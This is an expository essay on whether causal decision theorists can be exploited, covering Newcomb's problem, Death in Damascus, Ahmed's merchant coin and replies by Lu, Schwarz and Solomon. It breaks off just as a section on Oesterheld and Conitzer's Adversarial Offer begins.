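# Arguments that causal decision theorists can be made to pay for worthless bets, options and hedges

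## Causal and evidential decision theory, and what it means to be exploited

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. In its standard form, it uses the agent's credences (degrees of belief expressed as probabilities) and utilities (measures of how much the agent values each possible outcome). It ranks the available acts by expected utility, which is the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Since the 1970s, philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities to use as the weights.

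According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the highest causal expected utility, holding fixed one's credences about whatever the act cannot affect. This is roughly the act that would do the most good. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, which is roughly the act that would be the best news. Ahmed defends EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory* and summarizes it as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

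Causal and evidential decision theory agree about nearly every ordinary choice, because an act is usually good news exactly when it helps to cause something good. But an act can also be evidence of something it does nothing to cause. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* gives the example of carrying an umbrella, which is evidence of rain but has no effect on the weather.

Among philosophers who distinguish causal from evidential decision theory, CDT is the prevailing view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Since 2014, critics have argued against it with cases in which an agent who follows CDT buys things worth less than their price, takes bets that add up to a loss, or pays to avoid making its own next decision. These cases draw heavily on two older puzzles, Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus.

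### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick named Newcomb's problem after the physicist William Newcomb, who thought of it first. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, imagines a being who has never, so far as you know, been wrong about your choices, and who has often been right about people like you. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The being has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and it put the million there if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. You know all of this. In this and later cases, a predictor is any being or device that has already forecast the agent's choice and arranged the payoffs accordingly.

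| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential agent evaluates an act *a* by the formula

V(a) = Σ P(s|a) u(a, s)

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world, u(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*, and P(s|a) is the agent's credence in *s* on the supposition that she does *a*. A causal agent uses

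U(a) = Σ P(s) u(a, s)

with the restriction that the states must be ones the act cannot affect. The only difference on the page is that P(s) has replaced P(s|a). The letters go back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants. CDT has several other formulations, some of which use the probabilities of "if I were to do this, that would happen" conditionals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as equivalent wherever their background assumptions hold.

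Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and let dollars stand in for utilities. The evidential calculation, which also appears in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), is

V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-box) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

so an evidential agent takes the opaque box alone. She would do so with a much worse predictor, in fact with any predictor whose accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. For the causal calculation, let *p* be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Then

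U(one-box) = 1,000,000p

U(two-box) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

The same *p* appears in both lines because the agent cannot now change what is in the boxes. Two-boxing has an expected value $1,000 higher whatever *p* is, and the predictor's accuracy does not affect the calculation.

A simpler argument underlies the causal calculation. One option causally dominates another when it is better in every state of the world that the choice cannot affect. By this argument, you should take both boxes because doing so gets you an extra $1,000 whether or not the million is there. According to Slate, Nozick tried the problem on many friends and students, and almost all of them found the answer perfectly clear, but they disagreed about whether to take one box or both.

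Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning fails for some ways of dividing up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who argues himself out of studying for an exam because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. Newcomb's problem can also be divided so that neither option dominates. If the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", one-boxing yields $1,000,000 in the first state and nothing in the second, while two-boxing yields $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second.

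So some rule has to separate the good divisions into states from the bad ones, and causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what it is. A causal decision theorist allows dominance reasoning when the act has no influence on which state obtains. This permits dividing the states by the contents of the opaque box, but not by whether you pass an exam or whether the prediction is correct, since your choice helps to determine whether a fixed prediction comes out right. An evidential decision theorist allows dominance reasoning only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, so that learning what you have done wouldn't change your credences about the states. The contents of the opaque box fail that test, because your credence that it holds the million is 0.99 given one act and 0.01 given the other. Either rule explains the student's mistake, so the evidentialist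 can't simply be accused of forgetting about dominance, nor the causalist of forgetting about the predictor.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem a causal agent never has to work out *p*, which Lu calls a placeholder. The agent's credences about the state of the world do matter in Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced in the same 1978 paper.

*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes their telling of it. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides overnight to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Now suppose the man knows that Death keeps an appointment book, made up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and that he will die if and only if the book names the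 city he is in at the appointed time.

Give survival a utility of 10 and death a utility of 0, and let *q* be the man's credence that the book says Aleppo. He cannot affect the book, so

U(Aleppo) = 10(1 − q)

U(Damascus) = 10q

Neither city dominates the other, and the man should go wherever he thinks the book is less likely to send Death. But where he thinks the book will send Death depends on what he thinks he will do. Suppose the predictions are right nine times in ten, whichever city he picks, and let *a* be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. Then *q* = 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*), which is 0.1 + 0.8*a*. If he is certain of going to Aleppo, *q* is 0.9, so Aleppo is worth 1 to him and Damascus is worth 9. If he is certain of staying in Damascus, the figures swap. Deciding on either city therefore gives him a reason to choose the other, a problem philosophers call decision instability.

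The reasoning assumes that the man can have a credence about his own act while he is still making up his mind, which not everyone accepts. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, and he thought that Newcomb's problem rested on a mistaken assignment of probabilities to acts. James Joyce, one of the main defenders of CDT, replied that a deliberating agent may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including her own acts, although CDT does not strictly require her to. On Joyce's view, someone who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her acts to her earlier evidence about them, because the decision she is forming is new evidence. But such credences may be hard to measure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One common method is to see what bets the person will accept, and this may fail when the bet is about her own next act, because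 the bet can change how likely she is to perform it. Several of the arguments against CDT involve such bets.

If an agent can have credences about her own acts, we can ask whether an act is ratifiable, meaning that it still has the highest causal expected utility once she is certain of choosing it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea in the hope of making EDT agree with CDT, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes it as an equilibrium concept for individual choice. Harper and Paul Weirich later gave it the causal form used here. In Newcomb's problem, an agent certain of two-boxing has a *p* of 0.01. She values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. An agent certain of one-boxing has a *p* of 0.99. She values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable.

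In Death in Damascus, neither city is a ratifiable choice. Harper observed that tossing a coin would be ratifiable, provided that Death cannot foresee how the coin lands. Weirich ruled this out by stipulating that Death hunts down anyone who tosses a coin. Other problems have more than one ratifiable act, and causal decision theorists disagree about which of them may be chosen. Permissive CDT allows any ratifiable act, while best-equilibrium CDT allows only the best of them.

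Brian Skyrms approached problems like the man's, where he has no ratifiable act and no coin, by treating deliberation as a process over time. At each moment the agent computes U from his current credences to see which act looks better. He becomes somewhat more confident that he will perform it, revises his beliefs about the world to match, and computes again. Skyrms wanted these revisions to "seek the good", meaning that the agent raises his credence that he will perform an act only if that act currently looks better than what he expects overall.

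Say the man begins 20 per cent confident that he will go to Aleppo. Then *q* is 0.26, Aleppo is worth 7.4 and Damascus 2.6, so he becomes more inclined to go to Aleppo. By the time he is 70 per cent confident of going there, *q* has reached 0.66. Aleppo is now worth only 3.4 and Damascus 6.6, so his inclination towards Aleppo weakens. Armendt notes that the process will converge if the adjustments shrink in a plausible way. It ends where *a* and *q* are both 0.5, each city is worth 5, and the man has no reason to lean further either way. He has reached a deliberational equilibrium, a state of decision or indecision that further causal reasoning does not change. In Newcomb's problem, the same process ends with the agent confident that she will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty.

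The even split comes from the story's symmetry. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, value the man's life at $1,000, charge him $1 for the trip and make Death a perfect predictor. If he starts out 90 per cent confident that he will stay, staying is worth $100 to him and fleeing $899. The equilibrium is now at a credence of 0.5005 in staying and 0.4995 in fleeing. The fee moves the equilibrium so little because Death only has to be slightly more likely to come to Damascus for the trip to be worth a dollar.

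At equilibrium the man has a settled opinion about what he will do, but he still has to be in one city or the other when the appointment comes. Frank Arntzenius thinks that an ideally rational person is in equilibrium all along, and that describing step-by-step revision is just a way to find the equilibrium. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes a ban on foreseeable regret, so that anyone who can predict wishing she had decided otherwise is not fully rational. Joyce thinks that one's own deliberation supplies free and relevant information, which one must use before acting. He thinks that one may then pick either city, and that the regret that follows does not show that the choice was irrational.

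Armendt does not require deliberation to reach equilibrium. On what he calls unadorned CDT, the agent should perform whichever act looks best by her beliefs when deliberation stops, whether or not she has reached equilibrium. He suspects that in practice the accounts converge on the advice to "just pick". In *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz (2021) holds that CDT recommends a state of indecision in an unstable problem, rather than any particular act. This might be a special psychological state in which some chancy process, below the level at which the agent weighs reasons, selects the act, or it might just be her uncertainty about what she will do. When there are several equilibria, Schwarz prefers the best one.

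These disagreements affect how much an exploitation argument can prove, because a deal that exploits one kind of causal agent may not exploit another. A critic who wants to show that a causal agent will accept a bad deal therefore has to say whether the agent acts on her initial beliefs or only at equilibrium, and what she does once she reaches it.

The figure of 5 is also odd. At equilibrium in the symmetric story, the man values a trip to Aleppo as if he had an even chance of surviving it. Yet he thinks the book is 90 per cent likely to name whichever city he ends up in, so his credence that he will survive is 0.1, and V is 1 for either city. He is consistent, because 5 is the trip's value if he holds fixed his present, evenly divided opinion about the book, and 1 is the value of learning that he had gone. Still, a man who values his options at 5 while expecting to get 1 from them seems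 open to exploitation.

### Exploitation, Dutch books and foresight

Exploiting an agent here means getting it to accept an expected or certain loss that it was free to avoid. A mugging doesn't count, because the victim would lose the wallet whatever decision theory they followed.

Expected losses are awkward evidence in this dispute because the parties compute expectations differently, so the same purchase can be a loss by V and a gain by U. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) therefore regard a guaranteed loss as arguably more convincing. They look for a Dutch book, which is a set of deals, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss. The classic examples don't involve predictors. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. She thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a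 ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. She buys both, spends $1.20, and gets back $1 whatever the weather.

The bookmaker in that example knows no more about the weather than she does. A strict understanding of the term requires this, because a bookmaker with inside information can win money from anyone. A seller who has predicted the buyer's choice seems to have such information. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside. They also insist that the buyer knows all the rules of the game, so that none of the loss comes from surprise.

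A Dutch book is diachronic when the deals come at different times, which makes the agent's foresight important. For example, a bookmaker might sell you something at noon, knowing that you will regret it by one o'clock, and then let you undo the purchase for a small fee. If you see this coming, you may refuse to buy at noon. Choosing now in light of what you predict you will choose later is called sophisticated choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer set aside a simple buy-and-undo scheme because an agent who chooses this way may refuse the first deal. A diachronic Dutch book against a sophisticated agent has to work even when the agent foresees the later deals.

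A causal agent treats her present act differently from her future acts. She controls her present act, and when she evaluates it she holds fixed her opinion of everything it cannot affect. She predicts her future acts as she would any other uncertain fact about the world. Suppose that someone offers to sell her a turn at Newcomb's problem. She knows that she will take both boxes, so she expects the opaque box to be empty. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, she will pay at most $11,000 for the turn. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this kind of foresight to explain why it is hard to turn Newcomb's problem itself into a way of taking her money. An evidential agent evaluates future options in the same way as present ones, which Ahmed counts as a distinctive feature of EDT.

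If a causal agent loses money over a series of choices, each of which was right by her own theory, the loss need not show that she was irrational, according to a common view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends. Expected utility is a standard for options that an agent can adopt at will and immediately. A plan, which specifies one act for each choice point in a sequence, is not such an option, because the agent can carry it out only by making each choice as it arises. On this view, a sequence is rational if the choices in it are. A critic who relies on a diachronic Dutch book must therefore either identify a particular choice that is irrational or argue that plans should be judged by a standard of their own.

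Critics of causal decision theory looked for cases of voluntary loss because an older objection had made little progress. That objection was that one-boxers tend to leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich*, replied that the riches were reserved for the irrational and that two-boxers never had a million to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a decision theory cannot be expected to win the most money in every situation, since for any theory someone can invent a problem that pays people for following a different one. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains more broadly that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining what it means to perform well.

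A voluntary loss avoids much of that difficulty. We can compare what the causal agent did with what she could have done by declining the same offer at no loss, rather than comparing her with another agent who found better boxes in front of her. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem always gains at least $1,000, and she can say that she made the best of what was there. She would find it harder to say that about a purchase she was free to decline and now expects to lose money on.

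Someone might believe that one-boxing is the rational choice but stick with CDT anyway, reasoning that nobody will ever meet Newcomb's predictor and so the mistake will never cost any money. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this reasoning fails once other people can profit from a causal agent's choices, because those people then have a reason to set up Newcomb-like problems.

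## Dicing with Death, where the causal agent refuses a useful coin toss

Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (*Analysis*, 2014) adds a merchant to the story of Death in Damascus. As before, Death will come for you tomorrow in either Aleppo or Damascus, whichever he has predicted you will be in. For a small fee, Δ, the merchant offers to toss a fair coin that will decide where you go, Aleppo if it lands heads and Damascus if it lands tails. Death may well have foreseen whether you would accept the offer, but he cannot foresee how the coin lands, because it is indeterministic.

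Survival is worth 10 to you and death 0. *On Dicing with Death*, Lu's defense of CDT against the case, reproduces Ahmed's table of payoffs. In the version below, each row is a state, specifying the city where Death is waiting and how the coin lands.

| Death's city and the coin | You go to Aleppo | You stay | You buy the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo, heads | 0 | 10 | −Δ |
| Aleppo, tails | 0 | 10 | 10 − Δ |
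| Damascus, heads | 10 | 0 | 10 − Δ |
| Damascus, tails | 10 | 0 | −Δ |

For a causal agent, the states must be ones that her choice cannot affect. Lu argues that heads and tails can meet this requirement because the merchant can toss the coin even if she doesn't pay. This answers the objection that there is no heads or tails unless she pays for a toss.

As in the original story, going to Aleppo has a causal value of 10(1 − *q*) and staying in Damascus 10*q*, where *q* is your credence that Death is waiting in Aleppo.

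The coin has no connection with Death's appointment book. Whichever city the book names, the coin gives you an even chance of ending up in the other one, so

U(coin) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − Δ = 5 − Δ

The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, whatever *q* is. The coin is worth less than 5 for any positive fee, so a causal agent always values at least one city above the coin. If *q* is 0.3, for example, Aleppo is worth 7 and Damascus 3, and the coin is worth more than Damascus but less than Aleppo. If *q* is 0.5, the coin is worth less than either city by the amount of the fee. Even a free coin could at best equal the better city, and only when *q* is exactly 0.5.

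An evidential agent sees a bargain. Suppose that Death is right with probability *k* about people who pick a city for themselves. Then

V(Aleppo) = V(Damascus) = 10(1 − k)

V(coin) = 5 − Δ

and she buys the toss whenever the fee is below 10*k* − 5. If Death never makes a mistake, she will pay anything up to 5, which is half of what her life is worth to her. If he is right 99 per cent of the time, she will pay up to 4.9, and if he is right only 60 per cent of the time, she will still pay up to 1. Soares and Levinstein again put the value of a life at $1,000, and they price the coin at $1. Their causal agent values the toss at $499 and at least one of the cities at $500 or more, so she declines. They have trouble believing that even firm defenders of CDT would do the same if they were really in Damascus.

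The two formulas give the same value for the coin but different values for the cities. A causal agent who has reached deliberational equilibrium values each city at 5, although she expects to die in whichever one she ends up in. In the original story this value didn't affect her choice, because both cities had it. Here it leads her to refuse the coin, which would give her an even chance of survival.

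The causal agent keeps her money in this case. Critics fault her for refusing a valuable hedge, whereas in other cases they accuse her of paying for a worthless one. The evidential agent pays for the coin, which the causal agent considers a waste of money because tossing it cannot change which city Death is in.

She can't defend her refusal quite as she defends two-boxing, though. Two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing, but neither city dominates the coin. If Death is in Aleppo and the coin lands tails, following the coin would have saved someone who rode to Aleppo. So she has to rely on her credences, which depend on what she thinks she will do.

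Lu breaks the argument against CDT into three premises: CDT does not recommend the toss, the toss is the uniquely rational choice, and a theory that fails to recommend the uniquely rational choice here is false. The first premise follows from the algebra, and most replies concern the second.

### Indecision as a free coin

One reply is that the causal agent refuses the merchant's coin because her own indecision can randomise for her. Suppose she deliberates until she reaches equilibrium. Any acts to which she then gives some credence must look equally good to her, or she would keep leaning towards the better one. At least one city always looks better than the coin, so her credence in tossing it falls to zero, and she ends up evenly split between Aleppo and Damascus. In 1986 William Harper wrote that such an agent "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If her indecision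 will send her to one city or the other with equal probability, she doesn't need to pay the merchant for a coin toss. Lu adds that if she doesn't trust her mind to do this, she can toss the penny she would have paid him.

The agent's indecision would arguably behave like a coin toss. Soares and Levinstein argue that a rational agent's credences should be well calibrated. If she often faced problems like this one, and each time gave herself an even chance of going either way, she should go each way about half the time. If she instead went to Aleppo nine times in ten, she would have overlooked some evidence about herself.

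But something can look random to the agent and still be predictable to Death. Harper assumed that Death can foresee which chance device the agent will use but not how it will turn out, whether the device is inside or outside her head. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee how the agent's indecision will end, and that the merchant's coin is the only thing he cannot predict. Soares and Levinstein therefore call the agent's inner coin pseudo-random. She can detect no pattern in it apart from its bias, but Death knows how it will land. On that assumption, a causal agent who relies on her inner coin goes to each city about half the time and dies whichever one she goes to.

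Ahmed assumes that the merchant has the only coin whose fall Death cannot foresee. Armendt objects to problems that forbid or penalise randomising, because they place a restrictive outside constraint on the agent. But he also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding an option to it and then solving the new problem, and this warning seems to count against Lu's penny. If the agent had a free coin that Death could not foresee, she should obviously use it rather than pay for one, and an evidential agent would agree, but that doesn't tell us what she should do when the merchant has the only such coin. The assumption is not absurd either, since the fall of an ordinary penny, or the way a brain breaks a tie, may follow from facts that Death knows, while a truly indeterministic event does not.

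Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that the agent would be just as happy to go to Aleppo for certain as to randomize, if Death could not predict where she would go. She makes herself uncertain about where she will go only because she has no other way to make Death uncertain.

The difference shows up in a simplified poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949 and Zollman retells. Each of two players puts in a dollar. The responder's card lies face up and shows a number between 0 and 1. The bettor's card is hidden, and he may bet $2 or check. Suppose the face-up card shows 0.5. The bettor should bet whenever he has the higher card, and he should also bluff with half of his losing cards, since the responder could exploit any other rate of bluffing. He could toss a coin whenever he holds a losing card, or he could equally well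 bluff whenever his card is below 0.25. The responder can't see the card, so he can't tell this rule from the coin toss. The bettor needs only some information that his opponent lacks, and in most games he has it. In Damascus, if Death knows everything about the agent, the agent can get such information only by buying the merchant's coin.

Zollman also asks whether the agent would be content with the coin after seeing it land. If it lands heads, she still has to hire a camel, leave the city and keep going. If Death could foresee all the small decisions she makes in acting on the result, he could foresee that she would arrive in Aleppo, and she would want to toss again as soon as she saw heads. So Ahmed's story only works if Death can foresee neither the toss nor what she does afterwards. In that case, the agent who has seen heads has no reason to wish that it had been tails.

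### Four versions of Death

How well the free-coin reply works depends on what Death can foresee, and Schwarz worked through the possibilities in a 2017 blog post, *Dicing with death*. Death may be able to foresee the merchant's coin, whatever breaks the tie when a causal agent remains undecided, both, or neither. Schwarz first assumes that the causal agent does remain undecided, and gives these average payoffs.

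| What Death can foresee | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − Δ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When Death can foresee neither the coin toss nor the outcome of the agent's indecision, both agents survive half the time, but the evidential agent has paid for the coin. When Death can foresee only the coin toss, the coin is useless. The evidential agent then has no reason to prefer any of her options and may decide on Aleppo and die there, while the causal agent's indecision still protects her half the time. Ahmed's case is the third row, the only one in which EDT does better. Schwarz counts the first two as counterexamples to EDT.

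That count seems a little generous to CDT, because it lets the causal agent benefit from staying undecided and assumes that the evidential agent can't. If agents can choose to stay undecided, an evidential agent would do so in both of the first two versions, since it is the best news available, and she would get 5 as well. If they can't choose it, the causal agent gets her 5 as a side effect of having found no good reason to go anywhere. A counterexample needs only one version, so a causal decision theorist still has to respond to the third row.

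Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision there. On Skyrms's account, a deliberating agent leans towards an act only if it looks better than what she expects from her present state of mind. Being undecided is normally worth the average of the acts she is undecided between, weighted by how likely she is to do each. But it would be worth less if, for instance, it caused her severe pain, and it is also worth less in Ahmed's version. An agent who is evenly split between the cities values each of them at 5, but she expects to get 0 from her indecision because she knows that Death has foreseen how it will end. Aleppo, Damascus and the coin all look better to her than staying undecided, so she is not in equilibrium.

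No act or state of indecision is stable for the agent. As long as she gives some credence to going to Aleppo, Damascus looks better than her present state, and vice versa. If she is certain that she will toss the coin, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so she would do better to ride straight to Aleppo and save the fee. The merchant does not cause this instability, because it also arises without him if Death can foresee how her indecision will end.

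Schwarz finds the result awkward for defenders of CDT but also rather appealing. To explain its appeal, he supposes that you must give up your arms to toss the coin, since an evidential agent would buy the toss even if it were very expensive. If you are fairly sure that you will toss the coin, you should think Death is equally likely to be in either city. You then have a strong reason not to toss it, because you could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep your arms. Schwarz suggests that people may favour the coin because they assume that one of the three options must be rational and can see that going to either city is not.

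The higher price may not help him. People agree to lose a limb when they would otherwise probably die, and an evidentialist can say that the merchant's terms are no worse than a surgeon's. A causalist will answer that the operation makes the patient more likely to live, whereas giving up your arms doesn't change where Death will be. That is true, but it only restates the original disagreement. Someone who refuses the offer for this reason and rides to Aleppo with both arms should still expect to find Death there.

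If a causal agent has no equilibrium to settle into, CDT may have no advice for her. Schwarz also considers adding a rule that ranks non-equilibrium states of mind by what the agent would expect to get in each. Being resolved to toss the coin ranks highest, because it is worth 5 − Δ, while being resolved to go to either city is worth 0. With this rule, a causal agent buys the coin, and Ahmed's objection no longer applies.

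But for an agent who has no equilibrium, choosing the best act to be resolved on means choosing the act with the highest V, as an evidential agent would. When she is certain that she will perform an act, her credences about the world are the ones she has given that she performs it, so the value she expects is the act's V.

This matters more in Soares and Levinstein's Death on Olympus, which replaces the coin with a third place to go, Mount Olympus. Surviving is worth $1,000 to you. Climbing the mountain costs $1,001, but if you die there you talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501. Death has perfectly predicted which of the three places you will choose.

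| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, you would do better in either city than on the mountain. Yet people who go to the cities always get 0, and people who climb always get 500. Because Death can foresee how any indecision between the cities will end, the causal agent again has no equilibrium, and the extra rule would send her up the mountain. Climbing is causally dominated, so few causal decision theorists will accept this. They can reject climbing for the same reason they reject one-boxing. But if they also reject the extra rule, they no longer have a way to recommend the coin.

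Soares and Levinstein want to recommend both the coin and the climb without becoming evidentialists. They propose functional decision theory, which *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, develops further. A functional agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure had a different output, and she lets everything that depends on that output change too. If Death makes his predictions by running a copy of her procedure, then the city where he waits depends on its output, even though her journey has no effect on him. She concludes that if she chose Aleppo he would be there, so the trip is worth nothing and the coin is worth $499.

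To do this, she has to reason about what would be true if a mathematical function had a different value from its actual one. *Functional Decision Theory* says that the theory's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning. Still, the proposal allows someone to think you should buy the coin without accepting EDT.

### Whether anyone could predict the agent

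Lu doubts that the story makes sense. At equilibrium the agent does not know what she will do, and if she came to know that she was going to Aleppo, she would no longer be in equilibrium. It is therefore unclear how Death could have known weeks ago. Unless the agent can coherently believe that he did, she isn't facing a genuine decision problem, and we shouldn't blame CDT for handling it badly.

Lu considers two ways Death might predict your choice. He might be a statistician who fits many models to your past behaviour and uses the best one. But even if you have gone to Aleppo every Monday of your life, meeting Death on Sunday is likely to disturb the pattern, and he has no data on how you behave after such meetings. If you had met him many times before and survived, you would have good reason to doubt his powers. Alternatively, he might simulate your thinking, starting from your beliefs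 and desires and following the same procedure as you. Lu allows that this would explain the predictor's success in Newcomb's problem, where the simulation ends with a decision to take both boxes. In Damascus it ends with an even split between the cities, and Lu thinks that a perfect simulation of your deliberation could go no further.

The objection to simulation is too quick, because Death may be able to predict what the agent can't. Something in her has to break the tie, and if it is a physical process determined by earlier conditions, a good enough simulation could include it. Lu does not claim to have covered every possible explanation.

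Ahmed doesn't need a perfect predictor. If Death is right about 60 per cent of the people who pick a city for themselves, an evidential agent will still pay up to 1 for the toss, and a causal agent will still refuse to pay anything. Such a predictor is much easier to believe in. Zollman describes how the professional poker player Annie Duke faced an opponent, Erik Seidel, who knew her game well and adapted faster than she did whenever she changed it. She stopped trying to outguess him, switched to a strategy that minimised her maximum loss, and won.

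A causalist can say that Duke's situation was different. Poker players play many hands, and how Duke played one could affect what Seidel expected in the next. Making herself hard to read therefore caused him to predict her less well, which is a good causal reason for doing it. In Damascus the merchant chooses only once, and the prediction is already in the book. Perhaps people approve of the merchant's coin because they are used to situations in which being unpredictable does make an opponent predict less well.

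Lu makes a similar suggestion with a pair of penalty kicks. They come from an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, but they are the most direct attempt to explain away the appeal of the coin. In the first case, you are about to take a penalty against a goalkeeper who has saved 99 per cent of those he has faced by watching the kicker's face and small muscle movements. Your coach has given you a gadget with a button that delivers an electric shock, which leaves a small scar on your hand but instantly randomises the direction of your kick without affecting its power or precision. You should obviously press the button as you kick, and CDT agrees, because pressing it makes the goalkeeper's information useless before he can act on it.

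In the second case the goalkeeper has the same record, but he makes his prediction as soon as you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu hopes that most people will agree that you shouldn't use the gadget this time, since he has already settled on a side and the gadget would only leave you with a scar. Death is like the second goalkeeper. According to Lu, those who want to buy the merchant's coin are picturing the first one.

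The second case begs the question against Ahmed. It has the same structure as his own, with a scar in place of the fee. An evidential agent would press the button, reasoning that this gives her a 50 per cent chance of scoring, compared with 1 per cent if she picks a side herself. Only someone who already agrees with CDT about cases of this kind will share Lu's intuition, so the case gives others no new reason to change their minds.

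The diagnosis is more interesting, because it explains why people might have the wrong intuition about the coin. But an evidentialist can explain the intuition about the gadget in a similar way. It is very hard to believe that a man with his eyes shut could save 99 per cent of penalties, and readers who would leave the gadget alone may be assuming that he can't. Lu anticipates the complaint that no goalkeeper could do this, and replies that the same is true of Death. If so, both cases give us reason to distrust our intuitions about predictors whose methods we can't imagine. That would equally weaken the case for the coin and the case for leaving the gadget alone.

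### Averaging the chances

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends the causal agent without appealing to goalkeepers. He sets aside the fee and supposes that Death cannot even foresee that you will use the coin. At equilibrium, your credence that you would die in Aleppo is 0.5, but the chance is either 1 or 0, because Death is already in one city or the other. Tossing the coin replaces this unknown chance with a 0.5 chance of death, which is better for you if the chance was 1 and worse if it was 0. Since these are equally likely, Solomon finds it very plausible that you should be indifferent between the coin and the cities. Given that indifference, you should refuse to pay a fee for the coin.

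This is probably the clearest statement of why a causal agent sees no value in tossing the coin. But the claim that tossing is as likely to hurt as to help depends on the even credences she has while undecided. If she goes to Aleppo, she will be nearly certain that Death is there, and so that she passed up an opportunity to cut her chance of dying from 1 to one half. The same is true if she goes to Damascus. She can foresee all of this before she chooses, and an evidentialist will say that she should take it into account then. Solomon accepts that some readers will still find the case a problem for CDT.

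His main interest is whether risk aversion could keep causal agents out of trouble, and here it could not. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, on which an agent may give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. The value of a gamble with two outcomes is the utility of the worse one plus r(p) times the difference between the two utilities, where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. A risk-averse agent might have r(p) = p². When Death is equally likely to be in either city, each city is then worth 10 × 0.25, or 2.5, and the coin is worth 2.5 − Δ. If Death is more likely to be in one city, the other offers a better than even chance of survival and is worth more than 2.5. Since *r* never falls as *p* rises, the same reasoning shows that a causal agent will not pay for the coin, whatever her attitude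 to risk.

Solomon therefore disagrees with Joyce, who in 2018 treated Ahmed's case as equivalent to the Frustrater, a problem in which the agent can take a guaranteed $40 instead of gambling on one of two boxes. A risk-averse causal agent may well prefer the guaranteed sum. But the merchant sells only a different kind of gamble, so Solomon thinks causal decision theorists will need another way to deal with the coin.

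Lu concedes that causal agents will do badly in Ahmed's story if it is coherent and free randomising is impossible, but denies that this is the fault of their theory. Lu argues that rationality requires only that you do the best you can in your situation, and Death has put you in a bad one. One could just as easily invent a demon that punishes people for deliberating in the way CDT recommends.

Death does not single out causal agents, however. He will also find an evidential agent if she picks a city for herself, and a causal agent who buys the coin on a whim has the same even chance as anyone else. The comparison with a bad hand also fits Newcomb's problem better than this one. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have got the million by choosing differently. A causal agent who meets Death in Aleppo would have lived if she had stayed in Damascus, and would have had an even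 chance if she had paid the merchant.

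## The Adversarial Offer, where the causal agent buys a box worth less than its price

The causal agent who refuses the merchant's coin at least keeps her money, but in the Adversarial Offer, which Oesterheld and Conitzer described in 2021, a causal agent freely pays for something she will think overpriced as soon as she owns it.

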